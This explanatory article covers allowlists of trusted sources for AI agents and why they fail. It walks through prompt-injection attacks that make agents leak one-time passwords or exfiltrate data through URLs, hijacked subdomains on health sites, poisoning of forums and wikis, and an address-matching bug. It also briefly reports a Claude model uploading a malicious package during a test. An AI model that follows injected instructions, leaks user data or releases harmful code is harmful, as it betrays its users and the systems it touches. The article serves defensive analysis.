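# Trusted-source allowlists for AI agents: how they work and how they fail

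## What a trusted-source allowlist is

An allowlist is a list of the things a system may use, with everything else excluded. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the older term *whitelist* for a list of entities, such as hosts or applications, that an organization considers benign and has approved. A blocklist allows everything except what it lists, which NIST defines as the specific elements that a policy blocks.

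A trusted-source allowlist is a list of the sources an AI agent is allowed to read, usually the websites of government agencies, medical societies and scientific databases. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes steps by itself, such as searching the web and opening pages. The list is meant to make the agent answer from sources a knowledgeable person would accept.

Lists like this are older than AI agents. In 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) started the Vaccine Safety Net, a list for human readers, in response to a growing number of alarming and misleading websites about vaccines. It had 23 sites in 2005, according to UN News' *UN health agency recognizes 23 websites for providing reliable information*, and now has 118, in 50 countries and 41 languages. WHO evaluators check each site against 34 criteria, reject sites that represent industry, and require each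 site to disclose who owns it and who pays for it. Such schemes also take effort to maintain. Health on the Net, which certified health websites, ended in 2022, as *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) notes.

### One question, from search to answer

Suppose a parent asks an agent which vaccines a child is due at twelve months, and the agent's developer has limited it to six sites. Five come from the sample list in OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*: PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), the US register of clinical trials, WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Food and Drug Administration. The sixth is the American Academy of Pediatrics' site for parents, which has a page called *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026). The selection is fairly ordinary. The HPV Prevention and Control Board, a member of WHO's network, lists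 both the academy and the CDC among the network's English-language members.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends web search for questions that call for newer, more specialized or more authoritative information than a model learned in training, and a question about a vaccine schedule arguably calls for all three. The agent therefore uses retrieval. It finds documents and adds their text to the language model's input, and the model answers from them instead of from its training.

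Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *SePA*, describe a working agent of this kind, a health coach whose web searches reach only 35 domains (professional societies, major medical centers and PubMed). Applied to the vaccine question, its steps would run roughly as follows:

1. The agent rewrites the question as a search query and adds relevant context, such as the child's age.
2. It looks in a cache, a store of earlier results. If it finds a close enough match, it skips the search and goes straight to writing.
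3. Otherwise it sends the query to a search engine that returns pages from the listed domains only.
4. It downloads those pages and strips out menus and other clutter.
5. A second model scores each page for how well it fits the question. The agent cuts the best pages into pieces of 800 characters and picks the pieces closest to the query.
6. The language model writes an answer from those pieces, under an instruction to cite every factual claim.

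The allowlist acts at step 3, where it keeps a parenting blog or a supplement shop from reaching the agent, even if that site would have ranked first on the open web. The list has no effect on steps 4 to 6, which select for relevance to the question, so a sentence that fits the question well gets through regardless of who wrote it or how old it is. A cached page can also be out of date, since the live page may have changed after the copy was stored.

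The material that arrives at step 6 can be quite mixed. The CDC and the academy are authorities, meaning people treat their statements as reliable because of their standing, and they publish recommendations. The fullest form of recommendation is a clinical guideline, a document from a health body or medical society on how to treat or prevent a condition. PubMed leads to research papers, which vary a lot in weight. A preprint is a paper that its authors made public before peer review. A systematic review collects all the research on a question by a stated method, and a meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Ozolcer and Bae cite a meta-analysis which estimates that adding retrieval to language models in health improves their performance by a factor of 1.35. A journal may also later retract any published paper, formally stating that readers should no longer rely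 on it. The allowlist does not distinguish between any of these if they are on a listed domain. The listed authorities may also disagree with each other. Parker (2026), in *WashU Expert*, reports that the academy's childhood schedule has differed from the federal one since 2026.

### Two uses of the same mechanism

Developers put allowlists on agents for two reasons, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

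One reason to use an allowlist is security. A language model cannot reliably tell its user's commands from commands that someone has written into a web page. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in text that the agent will retrieve and the model follows them. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security team at the browser company Brave against Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. The team hid instructions in a page, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

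An attacker can then use a web address to get the stolen data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how the attacker tricks the agent into loading an address on the attacker's server with the private data attached to the end, and then reads the data in the server's logs. The user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background, as when a page loads an image.

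An allowlist cuts off many of these routes. Vardanyan's example is an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales database. Code outside the model restricts its network access to the two sites it needs, so injected instructions cannot send anything to a third. (OpenAI regards site lists as incomplete protection even here, partly because a trusted site can forward a visitor elsewhere.)

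The other reason to use an allowlist is to give the agent better evidence. This is more demanding. A list that keeps the agent from contacting hostile servers is sufficient for security, even if it lets the agent read a genuine government page with an obsolete vaccine dose. Salesforce is a safe destination for Vardanyan's agent but would be useless as a medical source. OpenAI has a safeguard that lets an agent automatically load only addresses that an independent crawler has already seen in public, and the company says this does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

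### The chain from address to claim

For an allowlist to improve evidence, four things have to hold between the address of a page and the claim that the agent takes from it:

1. The address belongs to the named publisher.
2. The publisher controls the text at that address.
3. The text is still in force.
4. The claim in the text is correct.

Software compares a page's domain with the entries on the allowlist but does not check the page's content. Whoever wrote the list established beforehand that each domain belongs to the right organization. Naming rules help with this: according to the banner on NIST's pages, a .gov website belongs to an official US government organization. That identifies the site's owner but does not show that any given sentence on the site is true.

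A site's operator may not control all the text on it, because many reputable sites publish other people's writing. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from a test of a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Reviewers rated some cited pages from Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal that most of the public considers politically independent, as untrustworthy. All of those pages were opinion pieces by members of the public, which Vísir publishes in a separate section from its news. An allowlist entry for the whole domain admits both sections. Allowing a whole domain can also admit product reviews and forum posts, which *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) treats as untrusted content and hides from the agent.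 Scientific databases raise a similar issue, because the operator of an index like PubMed did not write the papers in it.

Text can also go out of force while its address stays the same. A document is superseded when the same body replaces it with a later version, but the old version may well remain online. WHO's network asks its members to review and update their content at least every two years. A bare list of domains has no such requirement, but guidance can change more than once within two years. For example, federal officials cut the US childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026 and a judge halted the cuts in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

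Even a current page written by the publisher itself can be wrong. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in November 2025 the CDC revised its page on vaccines and autism, undermining its earlier, well-supported position that vaccines do not cause autism. The page's domain, publisher and official status did not change, so checking them would not have caught the error.

A break in the chain removes the reason for believing a claim, which was that a particular organization endorses it today. The claim may still be true, as when a superseded guideline is right about the dose or a stranger's comment is accurate.

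### Attacks and ordinary decay

Some of these failures need an attacker and others happen with nobody trying to cause them.

The main attack on evidence is poisoning, which means planting false or manipulative content where an AI system will train on it or retrieve it. Prompt injection can serve the same end by giving the agent instructions. For example, a poisoned page might state that a manufacturer has withdrawn a vaccine, which the agent then repeats as fact, while an injected page might tell the agent to leave that vaccine out of its answer. Poisoning can be very easy on the open web. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. An allowlist of health bodies would have excluded that page. To get past the list, an attacker has to place the content on a listed site.

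Trusted sources can also become unreliable through ordinary decay, without an attacker. The Icelandic service's archive, for example, holds 742 answers that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. Nobody has updated them since, and reviewers in 2026 flagged some as outdated. Retractions for honest error and superseded guidelines are also examples of ordinary decay. Fabricated papers are a less clear case because somebody did lie, though the target was usually a journal rather than the AI agent that later picked up the paper.

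The distinction matters mostly because decay and planted content call for different responses. Decay tends to leave a public record, such as a retraction notice or a newer version of a guideline. A status check, which looks up whether a document has been retracted, corrected, withdrawn or replaced, can therefore catch much of it. A planted comment has no such record. Attackers will also presumably look for the listed site that is easiest to write on, so one careless entry could expose an agent even if the rest of a long list was chosen carefully.

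### The case for using a list anyway

One advantage of allowlists is that checking a domain against a list takes almost no computing. An alternative is to have a model judge each search result by its content. *SafeSearch* (2025), a project that tests search agents for weaknesses, includes a prompt for such a filter, with instructions not to judge reliability only by brand recognition and to remove a result only on clear evidence in the content. This kind of filter can keep a good page from an unknown site, which an allowlist cannot do, but it needs an extra model call and can mistake a well-written fake for a reliable page.

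Lists are also predictable, because they treat the same domain the same way every time. Models that choose their own sources are much less consistent. In Einarsson and colleagues' main test, the system answered 287 questions by open web search and never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In a nearly identical run a few days apart, which collected the citations in a different format, it cited RÚV 50 times. An enforced list would limit the agent to permitted sites but would not determine which of them it favors.

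An allowlist is also easy to audit. OpenAI's search tool can return the address of every page the model consulted, including pages it did not cite, and anyone can compare that record with the list. Checking whether a model judged forty web pages well takes far more work.

An allowlist also keeps out unreliable sources. Einarsson and colleagues had the Icelandic service answer each question twice, once from open web search and once from the vetted archive. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined (35%), against 16 of 262 archive answers (6%). Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated. A closed archive is also stricter than an allowlist of live websites. Still,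 more than a third is a high rate for a system instructed to prefer authoritative sources. Web answers with flagged sources also read about as well as the others and stayed on topic about as often, so a reader could not easily have spotted the problem from the prose, which is a good reason to filter sources before the model reads them.

It is less clear whether filtering makes the answers more accurate. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 89% of the archive answers and 85% of the web answers factually accurate, a difference small enough to be chance. In a blind test by Ozolcer and Bae, four experts compared pairs of answers to ten questions and tended to prefer the ones that used retrieval from the 35 listed domains. But the other answers used no retrieval at all, so the result does not show how much the list contributed.

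An allowlist reduces coverage, the share of correct and relevant documents that get through. In the Icelandic test, web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time and archive answers 48.5%. Most of the archive failures were statements that the material did not contain an answer, which is better than a wrong answer when the question is about a child's vaccinations. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of this for public services because it concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list.

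## How lists are written, matched and enforced

The simplest way to write an allowlist is to name institutions one at a time. AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* gives the example of a drug company whose policy allows citations only to the US Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and the US register of clinical trials, so its list has three entries. Naming each institution lets the maintainer consider it individually, but the list leaves out any good source that nobody thought of.

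A maintainer can also allow a whole domain ending. Parallel, a company that provides web search for AI agents, accepts entries such as .gov. That entry covers thousands of sites, many run by agencies that have nothing to do with medicine, but leaves out WHO and most medical societies.

Listing a database such as PubMed allows papers from thousands of journals. A stricter maintainer might want only the journals in a particular index, a catalogue of journals that have passed some selection. A list of domains can't easily express this, because one publisher's site often carries many journals and only some may be in the index. OpenEvidence, a search service for health professionals, avoids this problem by searching its own index of peer-reviewed biomedical literature, according to *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues,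 2025).

Some maintainers reuse someone else's list. Einarsson and colleagues took theirs from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built for Iceland's referendum. The project sorts the domains it uses by confidence level. Reusing a list saves a lot of work, but it also carries over any mistakes in the original classification.

### Matching an address

A web address starts with a host, such as `data.health.example`, followed by a path to a page, such as `/measles`. In this case `data` is a subdomain, a named part of the larger domain `health.example`. Suppose a made-up health agency owns that domain and its maintainer is choosing between three kinds of entry:

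| Page | Exact host: `health.example` | `health.example` and all subdomains | Path prefix: `health.example/vaccines` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `health.example/vaccines/schedule` | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| `health.example/blog/guest-post` | excluded by no rule, so admitted | admitted | excluded |
| `forum.health.example/vaccines/thread-12` | excluded | admitted | admitted |
| `data.health.example/measles` | excluded | admitted | excluded |

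The last column follows Parallel's rule that a path entry also applies to subdomains. The path entry therefore admits a forum thread that the exact host entry excludes, even though it looks like the narrowest of the three.

OpenAI, Parallel and Anthropic all include subdomains automatically when a developer lists a main domain. This is convenient because large agencies spread their material over many subdomains, but it also admits any subdomain that the agency has forgotten about or an outsider has hijacked. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a developer can instead list a specific subdomain, which admits only that subdomain.

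Paths help with sites that mix their own material with other people's. An entry for Vísir's news section alone would keep out the opinion pieces that the Icelandic reviewers flagged, if the site keeps the two under different paths. Approving the whole host can be a serious mistake on a site where anyone can upload. Vulners' *Claude Code*, a copy of a security advisory, describes how Anthropic's coding agent had pre-approved all of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, including any pages that attackers put there.

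Path matching varies between products. Parallel's rule for `/blog` covers `/blog/post` but not `/blogroll`, and it is case-sensitive. Anthropic's web search tool accepts paths. Its web fetch tool, which opens a given address, compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. If a developer copied an allowlist with paths from the search tool to the fetch tool, the fetch tool would reject the pages those entries were meant to allow. In a copied blocklist, entries with paths would block nothing.

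Software can also compare addresses incorrectly. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records such an error in Claude Code before version 1.0.111, which checked only whether an address started with a trusted name. An attacker could have registered a domain such as `modelcontextprotocol.io.example`, which starts with the trusted `modelcontextprotocol.io` but belongs to somebody else. Ownership of a domain depends on the end of the name, so a correct check compares names from the end, one dot-separated part at a time. Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets agents read web pages, describes rules that do this, so an entry for `example.com` matches `docs.example.com` but not `badexample.com`.

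### A request in the prompt and a filter in code

A developer can put the list in the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) or in the search tool's settings. The model may not follow a list in its prompt. If the list is in the settings, software outside the model removes pages from sites not on the list before the model sees any results.

Einarsson and colleagues tested the first method by running their system with and without a list of trusted domains in the prompt. The list raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to 21%, so about four in five citations still went elsewhere. That is a poor result for something a developer might have taken for an allowlist. However, the test covered one system answering in Icelandic, and other models may well follow such instructions better.

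A single successful trial can be misleading about whether a restriction is enforced. In an example from OpenAI's guide to web search for agents, the prompt asks the agent to search NASA's website for why Mars looks red, and in a recorded run the agent did so. The example sets no list of allowed domains, so the agent could have used a different site.

The two methods can also be hard to tell apart. AWS's post has sample code for a software company with 200 customers, each with its own list of approved sources. The code puts the customer's list in the prompt and tells the model to include it as a filter in every search call. AWS's search service enforces any filter it receives, but if the model leaves the filter out, the search runs without the customer's list. AWS acknowledges that this "isn't hard enforcement" and recommends putting the allowed domains in the administrator's settings. However,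 if all 200 customers share one set of settings, that list would have to include everyone's sources, and a law firm's agent could still search medical sites approved for another customer. It would be safer for ordinary code to add the customer's list to each call, so that the model can't omit it.

Vardanyan argues for limits in code because even a 1% rate of successful attacks is too high if an agent can use someone's bank account and email. The stakes are usually lower when the list is only meant to improve the quality of evidence, and an occasional citation from outside it may be tolerable. But a developer who promises users that answers come only from listed sites needs a filter in code.

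Filters in code need testing too. A developer reports in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked domains got through in 13 of 213 cases. The report is about a blocklist, not an allowlist. The cause is unclear, but one reply suggests that the service may filter pages after retrieving them instead of before.

Even a perfect filter covers only its own tool, so an agent with a restricted search tool and an unrestricted browser can still open any page. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes a broader control, a network firewall that limits an agent's browser and code tools to approved domains.

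The model may also answer without searching. OpenAI's search is optional by default, and developers have to change a setting to require it. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude answers directly when it judges that a question concerns established facts. Such answers come from training data, which the allowlist does not filter. A parent who asks about a vaccine schedule could get an answer without the model checking any listed source.

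### Settings in current products

OpenAI lets developers list up to 100 allowed domains or 100 blocked ones. The filter works in the Responses API, but not in the older Chat Completions API or the earlier preview version of the search tool. A limit of 100 is enough for a handful of agencies, but not for WHO's network of vaccine sites, which has 118 members. Parallel allows 200 entries, counting allowed and blocked ones together.

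Anthropic accepts either an allowlist or a blocklist in a request and returns an error if the request contains both. Administrators can also restrict which domains their whole organization can search.

AWS added similar filters to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, on August 19, 2026. As AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) explains, an administrator can now set an allowlist, and the agent can pass further lists with each search. Each list holds up to 100 domains. The service combines them so that the agent can narrow the administrator's choice but never widen it:

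- For allowlists, it searches only domains that are on both. If the administrator allows sites A, B and C and the agent requests B, C and D, the search covers B and C.
- For blocklists, it excludes every domain that is on either.

In the first case the service drops site D without an error message, so a developer may not notice that a source is missing. The agent can also ask for pages published between two dates. The service then leaves out any page whose publication date it cannot recognize, which could include a good guideline with no machine-readable date. A recent date also does not show that a document is still in force.

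Parallel is the most openly skeptical of the four about these filters. It warns in its documentation that they can significantly reduce the quality of results by excluding relevant pages, though it gives no measurements of the reduction. It recommends them only where strictly necessary, for example when rules require particular sources or a task depends on a single publisher. Otherwise, it suggests that developers state a preference in the search instructions, such as for official documentation. This keeps more relevant pages available, but the Icelandic result suggests that a stated preference may not change much.

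### OpenAI's test for exact addresses

In its January 2026 post on the theft of data through web addresses, described earlier, OpenAI considered letting agents open links only to well-known sites. It found that this would help but not be enough.

One reason was redirects. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's server. Software that checks only the first domain would miss this. (Docker's fetch tool checks every redirect against the list again and stops before reading anything from a forbidden site, which deals with this particular problem.)

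The other reason was that a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless links, because people visit far more than a few popular sites. OpenAI was concerned that this would train users to click through warnings without thinking.

The company instead checks the exact address. It keeps an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent can automatically load any address already in the index. The company reasons that an address that was public independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. If the address is not in the index, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and lets them decide whether to open it.

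Anthropic's *web fetch tool* describes a comparable restriction. Claude can open only addresses that the user provided or that appeared in earlier results, so it cannot fetch addresses it makes up. Anthropic says some risk of data theft remains.

OpenAI says its test protects only against data leaking unnoticed through the URL itself. The test does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, that the page contains no misleading or harmful instructions, or that the site won't try to manipulate the user. OpenAI treats the test as one of several defenses, along with training models to resist prompt injection, monitoring, and ongoing attempts by testers to break the system.

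The test can't replace an allowlist for choosing evidence. A parenting blog with invented vaccine advice would pass because its pages are public. A new page on the CDC's site might fail until the crawler reaches it.

### What a list gains and what it costs

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages relevant to a set of medical questions. Of these, 300 are on listed sites, and 2% of them (6 pages) are wrong. The other 700 are on unlisted sites, and 15% of them (105 pages) are wrong. Without a list, the agent can use all 1,000 pages, of which 111 are wrong and 889 are correct.

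| | Pages admitted | Error rate | Correct pages kept | Coverage | Chance that ten pages include a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 1,000 | 11.1% | 889 | 100% | 69% |
| Listed sites only | 300 | 2% | 294 | 33% | 18% |
| Wider list | 500 | 3.2% | 484 | 54% | 28% |

The strict list cuts the error rate by more than 80%, but it discards two thirds of the correct pages. The wider list adds 200 of the pages the strict list excludes, chosen well enough that only 5% of them are wrong. It keeps many more correct pages for a fairly small rise in errors, so the strictest list is not necessarily the best.

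The last column matters because agents usually read several pages, so a low error rate per page does not make errors rare across a whole answer. The chance that ten pages from the original list are all correct is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one is wrong.

This assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not. Writers copy from other pages, and an agency that changes its position may change many pages at once. In the extreme case where all ten pages are right or wrong together, the chance of meeting an error falls to 2%, but when the pages are wrong, the agent has no correct page to compare with them. Checks on each document can catch some of these errors.

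The loss of coverage should also do little harm on common questions and much more on obscure ones, such as questions about a rare side effect that only a few specialists have described. If a fact appears on only one correct page, a list with 33% coverage admits that page about a third of the time. If it appears on five, and each has the same independent chance of being on the list, the list admits at least one about 87% of the time.

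### Studies of restricted and open search

Masanneck and colleagues isolated the effect of an allowlist by running the same models on the same questions with and without one. In March 2025, they gave three models from the AI search company Perplexity 130 neurology questions, half of them factual and half about clinical cases. Each model answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only two domains, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setup had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

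The list improved all three models:

| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, listed domains only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which has its own index of medical literature, scored 82%. Sonar, the weakest model, gained the most, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 11.7% by about a third. The two stronger models gained mainly because inaccurate answers became correct, and their rates of wrong answers hardly changed.

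When Sonar's open-web answers cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, their odds of a better rating were half as high. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the type of source made no significant difference. Stronger models may be better at ignoring poor pages. If so, today's models would probably gain less from an allowlist than these did.

The study's design also favored the list. The researchers wrote the questions from the academy's guidelines, which are published on the two listed domains, so the list covered nearly all the relevant pages. Doctors would sometimes ask questions that the guidelines don't cover, and the study did not test the restricted models on those. The study also could not easily reveal an error in the guidelines, because they supplied both the evidence and the standard for a correct answer.

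An older test, *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models*, found no gain from restricting 2024 models to CDC statements when they answered questions about infection control. GPT-4, the best of them, gave acceptable answers 98.9% of the time without the restriction and 97.9% with it. It made so few errors without the restriction that a list could hardly have improved its accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about harder questions.

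## How outsiders place content on trusted sites

A false claim can reach an agent with an allowlist only if it appears at a listed address and the agent's search picks it from everything else there. Outsiders can get onto a listed site by taking over an address that its owner has forgotten, or by posting where the site lets the public write. They can make the search more likely to pick their text by closely matching the questions people ask.

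*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that write long research reports, distinguishes publishing new pages for agents to find from making small edits to pages they already retrieve often. An allowlist blocks most of the new pages but not edits to pages on listed sites.

### Forgotten DNS records

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as `data.health.example` into the location of a server. A DNS record called a CNAME makes one name an alias for another. Organizations use these records when they run part of their site on rented cloud servers. For example, the made-up health agency from the previous section might build a measles dashboard on a cloud service, which gives the dashboard the name `health-dash.cloud.example`. The agency then adds a CNAME record that makes `data.health.example` an alias for that name.

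When the project ends, the agency shuts down the dashboard but nobody deletes the DNS record, so the alias points to a name that belongs to no one. Security researchers call this leftover record "dangling". If the cloud provider lets another customer claim the name, that customer decides what visitors to `data.health.example` see, without breaking into any of the agency's servers.

Checking the domain does not catch this, because the address does end in the agency's domain. Wiz, a cloud security company, notes that the attacker may also be able to obtain a security certificate for the subdomain, in which case the browser would still show a padlock.

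In 2025, Portal and Burton of the DNS security company Infoblox described a group they call Hazy Hawk, which takes over abandoned subdomains on a large scale. In February of that year, the journalist Brian Krebs alerted them that the CDC's domain was suddenly hosting dozens of URLs that referred to pornographic videos. Others advertised a British football match. All of them were on the subdomain `ahbazuretestapp`, presumably left over from a test on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The CDC had abandoned its Azure site but kept the DNS record pointing to it, so Hazy Hawk took over the subdomain by creating a new Azure site with the same name. Hundreds of pages appeared there, and search engines ranked them highly because of the CDC's reputation.

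The group had been doing the same to dozens of major organizations since at least December 2023. Infoblox's list of affected domains includes several that could easily be on a medical allowlist, such as those of Australia's health department, the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists, and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. It also includes the government domains of Alabama and California and those of universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and University College London.

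The group Infoblox observed used its access for fraud. Its pages sent visitors through a chain of advertising services to fake apps and to tech-support and antivirus scams. Portal and Burton found it remarkable that the group was not using such hard-to-find access for espionage. They report no attempt to spread false medical evidence, and an agent looking up a vaccine dose would be unlikely to retrieve a page about football. But the group controlled what appeared at a CDC address and could have put a well-written page about vaccines there instead.

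Finding a record to exploit takes effort, because cloud providers respond differently when a resource is missing and some, including Azure, have safeguards against this kind of takeover. Portal and Burton believe that Hazy Hawk has access to a commercial archive of DNS traffic and checks many candidates by hand. Takeovers have continued, though. *Dangling CNAMEs* (Rudgers, 2026) describes hijacked subdomains at Berkeley, Columbia and Washington University in St. Louis. Rudgers explains that the people who create and retire cloud services are rarely the ones who maintain the DNS records, so a leftover record can survive for years. Rudgers works for a company that sells DNS monitoring, but the explanation is consistent with Infoblox's advice to set up a process that sends a notice to delete the DNS record whenever a cloud service is shut down.

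A maintainer who inspects a hijacked page may not see what other visitors see. When Infoblox's researchers opened one of the CDC links through a VPN, they got only a message that the site had detected an anonymous proxy. From a home connection, the same link led to the scams. Hazy Hawk also copied pages from legitimate sites, probably so that automated crawlers would find nothing unusual. An agent running in a data center could easily get a different page than a person at home.

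The owner of an allowlist can guard against hijacked subdomains by choosing narrower entries, even though it can't fix another organization's DNS records. Under Anthropic's matching rule, an entry for `www.cdc.gov` would have excluded the hijacked subdomain, whereas an entry for `cdc.gov` would have admitted it. The narrower entry also excludes any useful content on the agency's other subdomains, so the owner has to find and add those subdomains individually.

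Outsiders can also take over a whole domain, because organizations register domain names for fixed periods and anyone can buy a name that its owner does not renew. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that attackers routinely buy expired domains for the trust still attached to them, and have done so with the domains of defunct banks. A national health agency is unlikely to let its main domain lapse, but a small medical society might after a merger, as might a research project whose funding has run out. An old allowlist entry would then admit whatever the new owner publishes. Checking periodically whether a listed domain has a new registration date would catch many of these cases.

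### Sites that accept public contributions

On a wiki or a forum, an outsider doesn't need to take over anything, because strangers write most of the text.

Moderators remove a lot of bad material, often quickly. Carlini and colleagues examined 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia. Of the edits that editors rejected, about half were reversed within five minutes, but about a third lasted more than an hour and a tenth lasted more than a day. An agent that reads the page in the meantime gets the bad version. If it caches the page, it may go on using that version after editors have repaired the original. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) therefore treats poisoned text in a stored index as a persistent problem.

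These figures also leave out false edits that nobody noticed. Plausible fakes can last much longer than obvious vandalism. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes how one contributor to the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of invented articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for more than a decade.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much one comment on a public page can change an agent's report. They asked three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and dietary supplements. Pages from Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and similar sites made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept coming up for different questions on a topic. For each topic, the researchers picked the most frequently retrieved of these pages. Their software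 then added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the short text that the search engine returned for that page, so they did not post anything online.

| Agent | Runs in which the altered text reached the agent | Reports that named the planted item | Share of reached runs that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

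A second test added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The planted words were less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of all reports named the item.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so agents with current models may well be more careful. Testing the attack on OpenAI's and Google's own research agents would have required putting false content on the real web, so the researchers only counted how often those agents cited sites with public contributions. These sites made up 12% of the references from Google's agent and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's.

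The results for health were mixed. For questions about weight-loss supplements, hardly any pages open to public contributions came up repeatedly, perhaps because health authorities' pages dominated the results. But the researchers also ran Co-STORM on 460 questions from online communities about supplements and similar substances, many of them unapproved drugs. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a compound that does not exist. Moderators of a supplements community on Reddit say people are already attempting this kind of manipulation there.

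An allowlist that leaves out sites where outsiders can post stops this attack completely, and the measured drop in quality was small. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of these sites, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still consider the loss of quality a serious drawback, because blocking also removes real people's experience, and they doubt that their scoring method could detect this. Losing that experience matters a lot for a question about which restaurant to choose, but it should matter much less for one about a vaccine dose.

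The alternative, keeping the sites and filtering out the planted text, is hard. One common filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, since some older attacks used garbled strings of words. The planted sentences in this study were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so the filter would have discarded the real posts first.

Sites that are mostly official but have a comment section, a patient forum or user reviews are harder for a maintainer to handle. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, propose assigning trust to parts of a page instead of to the whole source. Their software separates fields that the site's operator maintains from text that visitors wrote, and decides before the agent acts which facts it may take from each. The agent could then use a visitor's review to learn about the service at a clinic, but not to determine the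 clinic's address. In tests on agents that carry out tasks such as bank transfers and bookings, the software cut the rate of successful attacks from 93% to 9%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90% to 83%. Nobody seems to have tried it on medical evidence.

Code hosts and package registries are especially risky to allowlist because an agent may run the code it finds there as well as read about it. An entry for all of GitHub, a code host, has the same flaw as the one for Hugging Face, so a maintainer who wants one agency's software should list the path to that agency's account. Package registries distribute code for other programmers to install, and many let anyone upload a package. Willison (2026) reported that during a security test that year, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.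 According to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected the test to the real internet. A list of specific packages and versions is much safer than an entry for the whole registry.

### Poisoned training data

An allowlist does not filter the web text a model was trained on. False content in that text matters most when the model answers without searching, but it could conceivably also affect how the model interprets the pages it retrieves.

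Hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found two practical ways for an outsider to do it.

Outsiders can place content on a trusted site by buying its domain after it expires. Many large image datasets were vulnerable to this because they were lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright kept the maintainers from distributing the images, so each research group downloaded them separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Anyone who had bought an expired domain in the meantime could supply different images at the old addresses. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, would have cost about $60. Even on the day COYO-700M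 came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that were for sale for less than $1,000.

Altering a very small share of a dataset can be enough to change how a model behaves. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The resulting model misclassified an image of their choice in 60% of trials. This was an image model, so the figure does not carry over directly to a language model answering medical questions. They also bought a few expired domains for each dataset they studied and logged more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

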